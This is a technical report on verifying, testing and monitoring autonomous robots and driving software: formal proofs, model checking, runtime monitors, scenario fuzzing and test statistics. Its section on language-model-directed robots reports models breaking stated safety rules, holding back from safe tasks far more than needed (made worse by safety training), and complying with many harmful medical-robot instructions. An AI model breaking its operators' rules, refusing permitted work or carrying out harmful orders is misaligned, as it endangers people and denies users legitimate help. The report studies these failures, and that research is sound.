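Theorem proving suits quantities such as speed and distance, which have infinitely many possible values. It needs a precise statement to prove, a definition of the system and a list of assumptions. Suppose a robot is moving at speed v towards a person who is standing still at distance d, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate B. To show that it stops in time, an engineer looks for a condition that stays true throughout the braking:

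v² ≤ 2Bd.

As the robot brakes, v falls at the rate B and d falls at the rate v. Both sides of the inequality therefore fall at the same rate, 2Bv, so if it is true when braking starts, it stays true. While the robot is moving, v² is positive, so d is positive too and the robot has not reached the person. This argument covers every speed and distance. At 1 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop.

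Finding such a condition takes expertise. If the proof fails, the engineer also has to work out why, because a theorem prover doesn't supply a counterexample automatically.

### An unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

Early studies applied these methods to small models. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried model checking on an unmanned aircraft. They chose three clear, relevant rules from the UK's Rules of the Air, which ran to about 15,000 words.

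| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | □(approaching → direction = right) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □(changing heading ∧ ¬approaching ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬told otherwise → direction ≠ right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(taxiing → has clearance) |

The first two rules conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. The researchers avoided this by applying the second formula only when nothing is approaching. This exception is sensible, but it is not in the sentence they were translating, so an authority would need to approve it.

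The first model had four parts that exchanged messages: a decision-maker, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and navigation manager could raise alerts at any moment, so the search covered every order in which alerts might arrive. The model satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds.

The researchers then wrote a more sophisticated decision-maker in Gwendolen, a programming language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and plans. This agent had 44 plans, and checking a single rule took minutes or hours. To test the method, they planted an error so that the agent no longer prioritised avoiding a collision over navigating. The aircraft then turned right to avoid the other aircraft and immediately turned left to follow its route. The checker found the error, but the test did not measure how often real designs contain this kind of mistake.

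In the Gwendolen version, the formulas refer to the agent's beliefs. The head-on rule becomes "if the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is to the right". This is weaker than it looks because, in the published code, the agent adds the belief that an object is approaching only after it has recorded the turn. An agent that ignored the sensor's alert and never formed the belief would also satisfy the formula.

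The researchers also changed the agent so that it sometimes breaks the original rule. If the other aircraft starts to roll to its left, turning right could cause a collision, so the new agent turns left as well. They argue that a good human pilot would do the same. They replaced the head-on formula with three, for an aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right and one whose intention is unknown, and the agent satisfied all of them. However, the proof shows that the agent obeys a rule that the designers had rewritten to fit it, and only the aviation authority can say whether the new rule is acceptable.

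Fisher, Dennis and Webster generalised the approach in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). They verify an agent's choices, given its beliefs, and leave the effects of those choices to other methods. A search-and-rescue robot, for example, must not leave an area unless it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. It can satisfy this rule and still leave behind someone its sensors missed.

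The method also found bugs that nobody had planted. In a model of a satellite recovering from a broken fuel line, the researchers could not prove that the satellite would always return to its path, because it could try to go to two places at once if an order to move arrived during the recovery.

### A home assistant with a changing set of rules

Care-O-bot is a robot assistant from the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Germany. Researchers in Britain tested it in the Robot House, an ordinary suburban house fitted with sensors. Its control rules were stored in a database and grouped into behaviours, such as notifying the occupant when the doorbell rings. Each behaviour had conditions for starting, a list of actions, a priority, and a setting that determined whether another behaviour could interrupt it.

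In early studies, researchers translated these rules by hand into models for the checkers NuSMV and Spin, and proved several properties. The Spin model also included the occupant's daily routine. But the Robot House team kept adding and removing behaviours, and somebody had to revise the models after each change.

Gainer automated the translation in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant* (2017), an undergraduate dissertation. His program, CRutoN, converts the control rules into a NuSMV model and prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous. The user can also choose how precisely the model represents time, which helps keep the number of states manageable.

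Nobody had written a formal specification of what the behaviours meant, so Gainer worked out their meaning by analysing the rules and corresponding with the university that supplied them. If he misunderstood how one behaviour interrupts another, every automatically generated model would contain the same mistake. An authority would therefore have to examine both the proof and the translator that generates the models.

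More recent tools deal with this problem by giving the control program an exact meaning from the start. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a program that converts any behaviour tree into a formal model. Engineers can check this model and then run it on the robot, connected to its real sensors and actions. If the robot runs the model itself, there is no separate control program that could differ from it, although the sensors and motors remain outside the proof. Later tools for verifying behaviour trees include *BehaVerify* (2026).

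### Reading a counterexample

The ALMI design that finished its errand before calling for help broke the four-minute rule. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues describe, engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool then converts the diagram into the process language that Yaman and colleagues used to compare rules, and the checker produces the trace below, in which each "tock" marks one minute.

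| Part of the trace | Tocks since the fall | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MealTime, userOccupied.false, InformUser | – | The user is free, so the robot announces the meal |
| tock, FetchingIngredients | – | A minute later, the robot goes to fetch ingredients |
| HumanOnFloor | 0 | The user falls and the four-minute limit starts |
| tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients | 3 | The robot abandons the errand |
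| tock, tock | 5 | The limit passes without a call |
| humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport | 5 | The user agrees and the robot calls too late |

The trace shows the engineers how the robot spent the time. Getting assent and calling takes two tocks, so the robot must abandon its errand within two tocks of the fall. If it abandoned the errand immediately, it would call after two tocks. A faster call would not be enough if the robot could still spend five minutes on an errand.

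Measuring time in whole minutes makes the result less precise. If tocks are the ticks of a clock, a fall just after one tick and a call just before another could be almost five minutes apart with only four ticks between them, and the checker would accept that run. An authority that needs a strict four-minute limit should ask for shorter ticks, which increase the number of states, or for a three-tick limit in the model.

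RoboChart tools can also turn a verified design into code for simulation or for the robot, which reduces the risk that programmers reintroduce the fault. Calinescu and colleagues use the delayed call as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such faults are, and neither is the planted error in the aircraft study.

### Checking that the robot still fits the model

The braking proof applies to a real robot only while its brakes work as the model describes. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives a runtime monitor from the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that engineers do most of the proof in advance, and the monitor uses a few measurements to check what they can't prove offline.

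The monitor compares the robot's state at one step, x, with its state at the next, x⁺. It tests whether the model allows any run that leads from the first to the second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the starting condition as

⟨α⟩ (x⁺ = x),

where α is one pass through the model's control loop and ⟨α⟩ means that at least one run of α ends with the condition true. ModelPlex turns this into a check that the robot can carry out while it works, and proves that the check is correct.

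Suppose the braking robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.1 metres before the next decision and then needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it may continue only if the person is at least 0.35 metres away. If the controller commands the robot to continue when the person is 0.3 metres away, the monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes. The monitor sits between the controller and the motors, so it can block unsafe commands even if the controller is a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

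The monitor can also check the robot's physical response. With brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the speed should fall by 0.2 m/s in each 0.1-second step. If it falls by only 0.1 m/s because the floor is wet, the model no longer matches the robot's behaviour. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* distinguishes a bad command, which the software can discard before it takes effect, from a change that has already happened in the physical world. At half the expected braking rate, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. If it has only 0.3 metres, the monitor detects the problem too late to prevent a collision.

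### Testing the method on self-driving software

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applies this approach to the part of Autoware that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. Autoware is an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use on real vehicles.

Ishii used a simplified model in which the car heads for one waypoint, a target point on the path. If the waypoint is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, k is the curvature of the car's path and ε is the permitted position error, the model requires

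|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.

The waypoint must lie within a narrow band around the arc the car is following. For a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, with an error of 0.2 metres, the car may follow any left-hand curve with a radius between about 42 and 63 metres. Other conditions require enough distance for the car to reach the target speed.

Ishii used the KeYmaera X proof assistant to prove that the modelled car always stays within the band and has the right speed whenever it reaches the waypoint. A second proof shows that, while the car is moving towards a waypoint ahead of it, some sequence of commands will get it there. Earlier proofs for a similar model relied on features that the current version of KeYmaera X lacks, so Ishii had to redo them. An authority that wants to recheck a proof years later should therefore keep the version of the software that checked it.

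Next, Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in a basic simulator and in AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. A program divided the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a waypoint, and tested whether the model's conditions held throughout. The basic simulator produced 2,651 to 2,817 stretches and AWSIM produced 1,972 to 2,054, depending on the permitted errors. The table gives results for a permitted speed error of 0.8 m/s.

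| Permitted position error and simulator | Conditions held, waypoint reached | Conditions held, waypoint missed | Conditions broken, waypoint reached | Conditions broken, waypoint missed | Starting conditions not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, basic | 83.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.2 m, AWSIM | 77.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.05 m, basic | 63.9% | 0% | 6.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
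| 0.05 m, AWSIM | 43.7% | 0% | 3.8% | 39.8% | 12.7% |

Ishii found no stretch, at any setting, in which the conditions held but the car missed its waypoint. This adds to the proof, which shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. However, the stretches can overlap and all come from the same map, so they are not thousands of independent tests.

The share of driving that the proof doesn't cover may be the more important result for an authority. Even with the looser position error, the model's conditions failed in about 16% of stretches in the basic simulator and 23% in AWSIM. The analysis also leaves out 7 tasks in the basic simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording because of planning or control failures. The proof concerns following a path, not avoiding collisions, and the monitor never intervened because Ishii checked the recordings afterwards.

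Ishii also lists recent work closer to real products. König and colleagues (2024) used model checking on an industrial driving planner and tested the counterexamples in simulation. Nenchev and colleagues verified the code of an adaptive cruise control system. In 2025, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer used ModelPlex to build a safeguard for a neural network that controls a car.

### What a regulator could accept

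Different parts of a robot's software need different kinds of evidence. Fisher and colleagues propose a framework with three layers. The reactions layer handles fast control, such as an autopilot holding a course. The rules layer makes decisions governed by written rules, and the principles layer deals with situations that the rules don't cover or where following them would be dangerous.

| Layer | Evidence a regulator could accept | Main limitation |
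|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Theorem proving about control and motion, with simulation and physical tests | The physical model may be inaccurate |
| Rules | Model checking of the decision-making software, with tests and runtime monitoring | The software may act on false beliefs |
| Principles | Model checking of explicit priorities between rules | Few examples exist, and the law may not allow the exception |

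A robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs the principles layer, because it can switch itself off in almost any unusual situation, but an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash can't do that. Fisher and colleagues describe an aircraft that must either come down among people or disobey its orders by crossing a virtual boundary around an unpopulated area. It should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. A regulator could accept a proof that the aircraft ranks these options correctly, but the regulator would first have to publish the ranking.

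Some authorities may refuse to let a robot break a rule even in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit, even to save a life. Under such a law, proving that a car speeds only in life-threatening emergencies would also prove that it is designed to break the law.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that a regulator look for further requirements by starting from how it licenses people. A flying test that assesses physical skill can become a series of simulations. Software could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them, so the regulator should use scenarios or proofs instead. It must also test abilities that people are assumed to have without being tested, such as recognising an alarming noise.

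Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. Fisher, Dennis and Webster see an advantage in software agents, because a regulator can examine their goals and choices directly. The regulator can do this only if the software represents those goals and choices explicitly. An end-to-end driving system, for example, has no separate rules layer to check.

### The proof covers the model

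The main objection to all these proofs is that accidents often start outside the model. A camera may miss a person, a gripper may slip, or someone may do something no engineer considered.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this and divide the problem in two. Model checking can settle whether the agent makes the right choices given its beliefs, but checking how accurate those beliefs are needs different methods. If tests show that the search-and-rescue robot's sensors reliably detect survivors, engineers can combine that result with the proof about its choices and conclude that it won't leave anyone behind. The conclusion is only as reliable as the sensor tests, but at least the assumption is explicit and someone can check it.

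Runtime monitors also depend on accurate beliefs. If a neural network estimates that the person is 3 metres away instead of 0.3, the braking monitor will allow the robot to continue. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor is valid only if the software correctly translates physical and neural states into the events that the monitor reads. Engineers can also prove some properties of a model that they can't monitor directly on a running system.

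### Combining proof, simulation and experiment

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked one task in three ways to try to find such errors. BERT 2, a humanoid robot without legs, had to hand a person a part for a table they were assembling together. It was supposed to let go only after its sensors showed that the person was looking at the part, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. The researchers set the success rate for the handover at 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

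The first check of BERT 2 used a formal model of about 300 lines and a tool that calculates probabilities. In the model, the robot's sensors were right 95% of the time, which was a guess, and the person always behaved correctly. The calculated success rate reached 99.9995% because the robot could keep checking its sensors for up to 100 seconds.

In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the part before the person could take it, which was impossible in the formal model. But the simulation overstated how often the robot dropped the part. When the researchers tested the real robot's grip 100 times, it dropped the part only three times.

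Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In seven failures the robot didn't detect the person's pull, in three it lost track of the part, and in two it dropped the part. If the trials are independent, the true success rate is probably between about 80% and 93%. BERT 2 therefore met the laboratory target but not the factory one, and the formal proof's result for the factory was wrong.

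The researchers used these results to correct the simulation and then the formal model, until all three methods closely agreed. This makes the formal model more useful for exploring other situations, but the agreement is weak independent confirmation. For example, they adjusted the simulated pulling force by trial and error until the failure rate resembled the experiment's. A stronger test would be to predict the results for a new group of people before running the trials.

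The volunteers were also unusually easy for the robot to work with. Eight of the ten had experience in robotics, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. None reached for the part while looking away, so the trials could not show how often the robot would wrongly classify a person as ready. That error is the one most likely to make the robot drop a part on someone's foot. Estimating its rate would require trials with people who are distracted, tired or new to the robot.

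## Testing robots against the rules in simulation and on tracks

The handover trials with BERT 2 revealed errors that a formal proof had missed, because people were taking real parts from a real robot. Tests run the robot's actual software, and often the robot itself, so they don't depend on a correct model of the design. *System-level verification*, a short guide from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, says to expect most of the evidence about a complete system to come from testing, in the real world or in simulation. However, a test covers only the situations somebody chose to run.

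### Building a test from a rule

In scenario-based testing, engineers put the robot through a set of defined situations, or scenarios. They list the features that vary within the operational design domain, such as road layout, markings, weather and other road users, and combine them into scenarios. They then choose numbers for each scenario, such as the gap and the difference in speed when a car cuts in ahead.

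Nobody can test every combination of scenario features. Ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and varying speeds and distances adds more. Large collections of scenarios also contain a lot of repetition. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 227 descriptive tags to sort 5,897 scenarios from OnSite, a public dataset of Chinese traffic, and found only 896 distinct combinations of tags. The number of scenarios in a test programme is therefore a poor measure of its coverage.

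Software records a trace of each test and checks it against the formal rule to decide whether the robot passes. Writing the rule as a formula often means settling questions that the law left open. For example, Article 38 of China's traffic regulations lets vehicles that have crossed the stop line continue when the light is yellow. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) turns the article into conditions on speed, distance and time. Under these conditions, a car that is close to the line but has not reached it must slow to below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

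The formula also turns a permission into a duty. The article allows vehicles to go on green, but the formula requires a car to move within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way. A car that waits longer fails the test, even though it hasn't broken the article.

For robot arms, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) sets limits such as 200 newtons of contact force and a 15-degree tilt of a held object. A robot can meet limits like these by doing nothing, so *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports how often the robot engaged with the task and how often it broke a rule when it did. Its tests include rules such as not lifting a jar before closing its lid.

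### Searching for violations

Engineers call the margin by which a trace keeps or breaks a formula its robustness score, and they use it to guide the search for violations. Suppose a car must always stay below 80 km/h, and let v(t) be its speed at time t. The score for a test is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = min (80 − v(t)).

With a speed limit of 80 km/h, a test in which the car peaks at 60 km/h scores 20, one in which it peaks at 78 scores 2, and one in which it peaks at 85 scores −5. The first two tests pass, but search software builds its next scenarios from the one that scored 2, perhaps by moving another vehicle or changing the weather, because a small change might push the score below zero. When several conditions must hold together, the score is the lowest of their margins.

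Sun and colleagues built LawBreaker, a tool that uses such scores to search for violations of Chinese traffic law. It reverses the sign, so the car that reached 85 km/h scores 5. It begins with 20 random scenarios, keeps those closest to a violation, and varies and recombines them for 20 generations, for a total of 420 tests. It also searches separately for different ways of breaking the same rule. For example, a rule of the form "if a or b, then c" can be broken when a is true without c or when b is true without c.

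Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules they tested. In one case it hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. The newer version broke all 14 and the older one broke 12. The researchers attribute the difference to a deep-learning model that made the newer version drive more aggressively.

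In about 10,000 tests, the searches also produced 173 in which Apollo broke a rule and caused an accident. This ratio is not a crash rate, because the searches deliberately selected dangerous scenarios. Of the 82 possible ways to break the rules, a search guided by the scores found only about 23 on average, while the same number of random tests found 20.

Later tools are much more effective. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tools on ten Chinese and American traffic rules, mostly about junctions, crossings and parking, with three hours of processor time for each tool. The paper's own tool, SLaFE, made Apollo break all ten rules. VioHawk made it break nine, ABLE three and LawBreaker two. SLaFE took 5.1 minutes per rule on average, and VioHawk took 9.0.

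SLaFE uses a language model to work out from a law where and when the car must not be, for example on a crossing while a pedestrian is using it. Its score is the share of the area the car can reach that is forbidden. SLaFE also reuses promising scenarios across rules about similar places. When Liu and colleagues switched this reuse off, the tool found nine violations and took 8.6 minutes for each.

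The software under test has changed less than the search methods. Liu and colleagues used Apollo 7.0 and a 2021 version of the LGSVL simulator, so their results show that searching has improved, but not whether today's driving software obeys the law any better. Companies may also struggle to use these tools. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a similar tool promising, but many of their own scenarios were recordings that they could not freely modify.

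### Twenty driving systems on a proving ground

In April 2026, Jian and colleagues reported a test of 20 driving systems in real cars, with virtual traffic around them. They describe the systems as entries from leading research institutions in a national competition, so these were not commercial robotaxis. The competition was almost certainly the 2025 OnSite Autonomous Driving Challenge, which Tongji University organised with China's Ministry of Transport. *OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) published data from that challenge, which also had 15 scenarios and 20 teams, and the two papers share authors.

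Each team's software drove a car once around a closed proving ground, for about ten minutes. A traffic simulator generated the other road users and sent their positions to the car's computer. The car's brakes, tyres and steering were real, but the pedestrians were virtual, so a mistake could not injure them. Because the software received the road users' positions as data, a failure to give way was more likely to come from a bad decision than from a camera missing a road user.

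Seven of the scenarios were emergencies, such as an ambulance running a red light from behind an obstruction. Four concerned traffic flow, for example at a roundabout. The other four concerned rules, such as not entering a junction when the road beyond it is full.

Jian and colleagues judged the driving with a monitor based on 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. A provision applies when the scene has all the features it mentions. A language model then sorts the applicable provisions into what the car must do and what it must not do. In a separate test against requirements that people had derived by hand, this method scored 73.3 out of 100 for duties and 77.2 for prohibitions on F1, which here measures shared words. The best alternatives scored 36.4 and 39.0. The method still makes many errors, so it matters that experts verified the monitor's results from the proving ground.

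| Rules | What the systems did wrong | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way | Failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, or pedestrians on marked crossings | More than half |
| Lane markings | Crossed double solid yellow lines, changed lanes across solid white lines, or kept straddling dashed lines | 85% |

Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat an ambulance or a pedestrian only as an obstacle, with no information about who has priority. This is plausible, since a car can keep a safe distance from an ambulance and still force it to brake.

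The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the percentages do not measure how often these systems would break the law in ordinary driving. Some of the lane-marking violations may have been sensible. In one scenario a broken-down vehicle blocks the right-turn lane, and the competition allowed for the possibility that a car would have to break a rule to get past.

The competition's scoring gave teams little reason to be careful about traffic law. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues give, a team in that scenario lost at most one point out of 100 for one violation, but up to 19 for taking twice the ideal time. Still, the second-placed system had a perfect compliance score and finished only 0.02 points behind the winner.

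The average compliance score was 86.5 out of 100, even though most systems failed to give way. An average can be high even when a system never yields to ambulances, so an authority should ask for separate results for each rule.

### Robots directed by language models

Some robots choose their actions using a language model or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. The 2026 study *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* tests whether such models keep stated rules. Four language models directed a humanoid robot under five safety rules that they had to follow throughout each session. Each model completed ten sessions of 100 turns, five with access to the full conversation and five with limited access to it.

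With the full conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules in 500 turns and Claude broke four. A small local model, qwen3:8b, committed 156 violations. With the limit, Gemini and Claude each committed one. These rare violations happened because the models treated sensor readings as exact, although the readings could be wrong by 0.1 metres. If a rule requires a distance of one metre and the sensor reads 1.02, the person may be only 0.92 metres away. Adding a margin to the rule could prevent this.

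*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, but it concerns judgement about hazards more than obedience to stated rules. It presents 1,092 single images and 540 image sequences, each with an instruction. The model must decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In a sequence, the model may also have to recover from a mistake or call a person. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies the hazard and proposes a workable action.

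| Result | Claude Opus 5.5, images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, images | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 56.1% | 61.5% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Simply proceeded when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person | 4.6% | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Did not simply proceed with a safe task | 49.2% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of the 16 existing models on both parts. Both models were far more likely to hold back from a safe task than to carry on with a dangerous one, so the low scores are mostly not due to recklessness. They also had trouble turning a correct judgement into a suitable action. In sequences that called for precautions, when GPT-6 Astra had identified the hazard and chosen the right response, it still proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time.

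Safety training can make excessive caution worse. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its score on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but it also held back in 71.9% of the safe sequences, up from 47.4%. No robot moved in these tests, which used images from AI-generated video. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human experts about 93% of the time.

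Models can do much worse when the instruction is harmful. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests 72 language models on 270 harmful instructions for medical robots, based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The average violation rate in simulation was 54.4%. The researchers suspect that models refuse less often when they must answer in the structured format that robot software needs. If so, a model's behaviour as a chatbot is a poor guide to its behaviour in a robot.

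A safe plan can also lead to unsafe movements. In *SENTINEL* (2025), agents performing simulated household tasks reached their goals safely much less often than their plans had suggested, often because of errors in the detailed commands. An authority should therefore test the movements as well as the plan.

One remedy is to keep the rules in a formal language outside the model. *STeP* (2026) describes a system that writes an instruction's requirements in signal temporal logic and uses them throughout the task. Two comparison systems without these explicit formulas often broke added requirements about space and timing.

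### What a clean result shows

Suppose a robot passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the ALMI robot passed 1,000 tests with staged falls, a fleet of these robots attending 10,000 real falls could still fail to call for help in time in about 30 of them. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

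Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, show how easily a short series of tests can miss a problem. They simulated a car that has to change lanes on a motorway to avoid an obstacle, with random errors in what its sensors detect. They used 100,000 runs to estimate the true violation rates for four traffic rules, then compared these with the rates that 250 ordinary runs would show.

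| Rule | Rate in 100,000 runs | Estimate from 250 ordinary runs | Estimate from a guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.88% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0% | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.005% | 0% | 0.035% |

For 250 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.2%. The three rates that the ordinary runs missed are below this, so the bound was correct, but a tester who reported that the car never broke those rules would have been wrong in all three cases.

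The guided search uses robustness scores to estimate how often rare failures occur. It starts with 250 runs and discards the 25 with the widest margins. To replace them, it copies riskier runs up to a critical moment and simulates the remainder of each with new sensor errors. Each round keeps nine-tenths of the runs, so the software can estimate the violation rate by multiplying these fractions across rounds. The method worked well for three rules but overestimated the lowest violation rate about sevenfold.

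The 3/n bound assumes that testers draw trials at random from the conditions the robot will face. Chosen scenarios, such as the 15 that an expert panel provided for the OnSite competition, don't meet this assumption. A thousand daylight tests without a failure don't bound the failure rate at night. Estimating a failure rate for ordinary use requires a representative sample, such as records from normal service.

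Repeated tests may not be independent either. Suppose the 1,000 staged falls consist of 50 repeats in each of 20 rooms, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given room. The falls then count as only 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%. Gemini's 500 clean turns would give a bound of 0.6% per turn if they were independent, but they came from only five conversations. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* concludes that violation-free operation "can thus be bounded but not certified".

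A scenario that the robot passes may also be very close to one it fails. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) took simulated drives in which an earlier search had found no failure and looked for failures in similar scenarios. For one driving system, it found 31 more, almost as many as the 33 from the earlier search.

Simulators further limit the evidence because they leave out some relevant conditions. Sun and colleagues identified 60 Chinese traffic rules relevant to automated cars and could write 57 as formulas, but they could test only 24. The LGSVL simulator had no railway crossings or arrow-shaped traffic lights, for example, and they could not test any of the 12 motorway rules. They also gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so the tests could not reveal a failure to detect a pedestrian. Innes and Ramamoorthy included sensor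 errors using a model fitted to real data, but their estimates depend on that model being accurate.

Running more simulations does not solve this problem, because no number of runs will expose a failure if the simulator never produces the condition that causes it. Testers can look for missing conditions by repeating some of the scenarios with the real robot, as Webster and colleagues did with BERT 2's grip.

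## Monitoring and correcting robots while they run

A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot's behaviour while it works, including in conditions that no simulator covered. It reads the trace of events as they happen and compares it with a formal rule. This takes much less computation than model checking because the monitor examines one run instead of every possible run. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *ROSMonitoring 2.0* that the computation grows only polynomially with the length of the trace, so a modest on-board computer can often keep up.

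### Turning a rule into a monitor

Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, set two battery rules for a service robot and tried their monitors in simulation and on R1, a humanoid. The battery must never fall below 20%. If it falls below 30% while the robot is on its way somewhere, the robot must eventually go to its charging station. The gap between the two figures reflects an assumption that 10% of the charge will get the robot to the station from anywhere. If b is the battery level, the rules are roughly

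□(b ≥ 20)

□(b < 30 → ◇ recharge).

Software compiles each formula into a small state machine. The machine for the 20% rule has two states, "fine" and "broken". It stays in "fine" while readings are 20 or more, and moves permanently to "broken" at the first lower reading. The machine for the recharge rule moves from "nothing owed" to "recharge owed" when a reading is below 30, and moves back when the robot goes to the station. The monitor stores only the current state of each machine, not the whole trace.

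The monitor returns one of three verdicts. Let u be the trace so far and w any infinite continuation of it.

- **Kept:** uw satisfies the rule for every w.
- **Broken:** uw satisfies the rule for no w.
- **Not yet known:** some continuations satisfy the rule and others don't.

Suppose the robot carries on with an errand when its battery is low. The last column adds a 30-second deadline for the robot to set off for the station.

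| Time | Event | Never below 20% | Below 30%, eventually recharge | Below 30%, set off within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Battery at 31% | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 2:00 | Battery at 29% | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known, timer starts |
| 2:31 | Still on the errand | Not yet known | Not yet known | Broken |
| 22:00 | Battery at 19% | Broken | Not yet known | Broken |
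| 62:00 | Battery flat | Broken | Not yet known | Broken |

If the recharge rule has no deadline, the monitor can never declare it broken, because any finite trace could continue in a way that satisfies it. Even if the robot is standing in a corridor with a flat battery, somebody could swap the battery and send the robot to its station. The monitor can't declare the rule kept either, because the robot could always run low again and never recharge. The monitor can declare the 20% rule broken, but it can't declare that rule kept unless the authority limits it to a period such as an eight-hour shift.

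Colledanchise and colleagues therefore use a logic with time limits, such as the 30-second deadline in the table. The monitor needs only a timer in its "recharge owed" state. Some tools express the same rule in terms of past events, requiring that there never be a low-battery reading more than 30 seconds old with no departure since. Because this version depends only on what has already happened, the monitor can determine immediately whether the robot has complied.

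The deadline also has to fit the 20% rule. Suppose the robot uses r% of its battery per minute on errands, and the trip to the station uses up to c%. If it leaves D minutes after reaching 30%, it arrives with at least 20% only if

rD + c ≤ 10.

With r = 0.5 and c = 7, the longest safe delay is six minutes. With a ten-minute deadline, the robot could obey the recharge rule and reach the station with 18% charge.

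These monitors read messages between software components, so they check the reported battery level, not the actual one. In Colledanchise and colleagues' example, the formula requires the level to be above 20 if the battery reader replies "ok". A reading of exactly 20 breaks this formula, though it doesn't break the English rule. More seriously, the formula is satisfied automatically if the battery reader returns an error, so the monitor records no violation when the sensor is disconnected. A further rule requiring a valid reading every few seconds could close this gap. The tests on R1 showed that such monitors can run alongside ordinary robot software, but not how many faults they would catch in service.

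### Where the monitor sits

What a monitor can prevent depends on its connection to the rest of the robot.

| Arrangement | Response to a violation | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive monitor | Records or reports it | Repeats, if someone acts on the report | The violation itself |
| Filter between planner and motors | Blocks or changes the command | Violations that begin with a command | Violations with a physical cause, such as a failed brake |
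| Switch to a backup controller | Hands control to simpler software | Violations that the backup can still avoid | Violations after a late switch |
| Model-based supervisor with a self model | Warns, or changes the mission | Continued work outside certified limits | Faults that its models don't describe |

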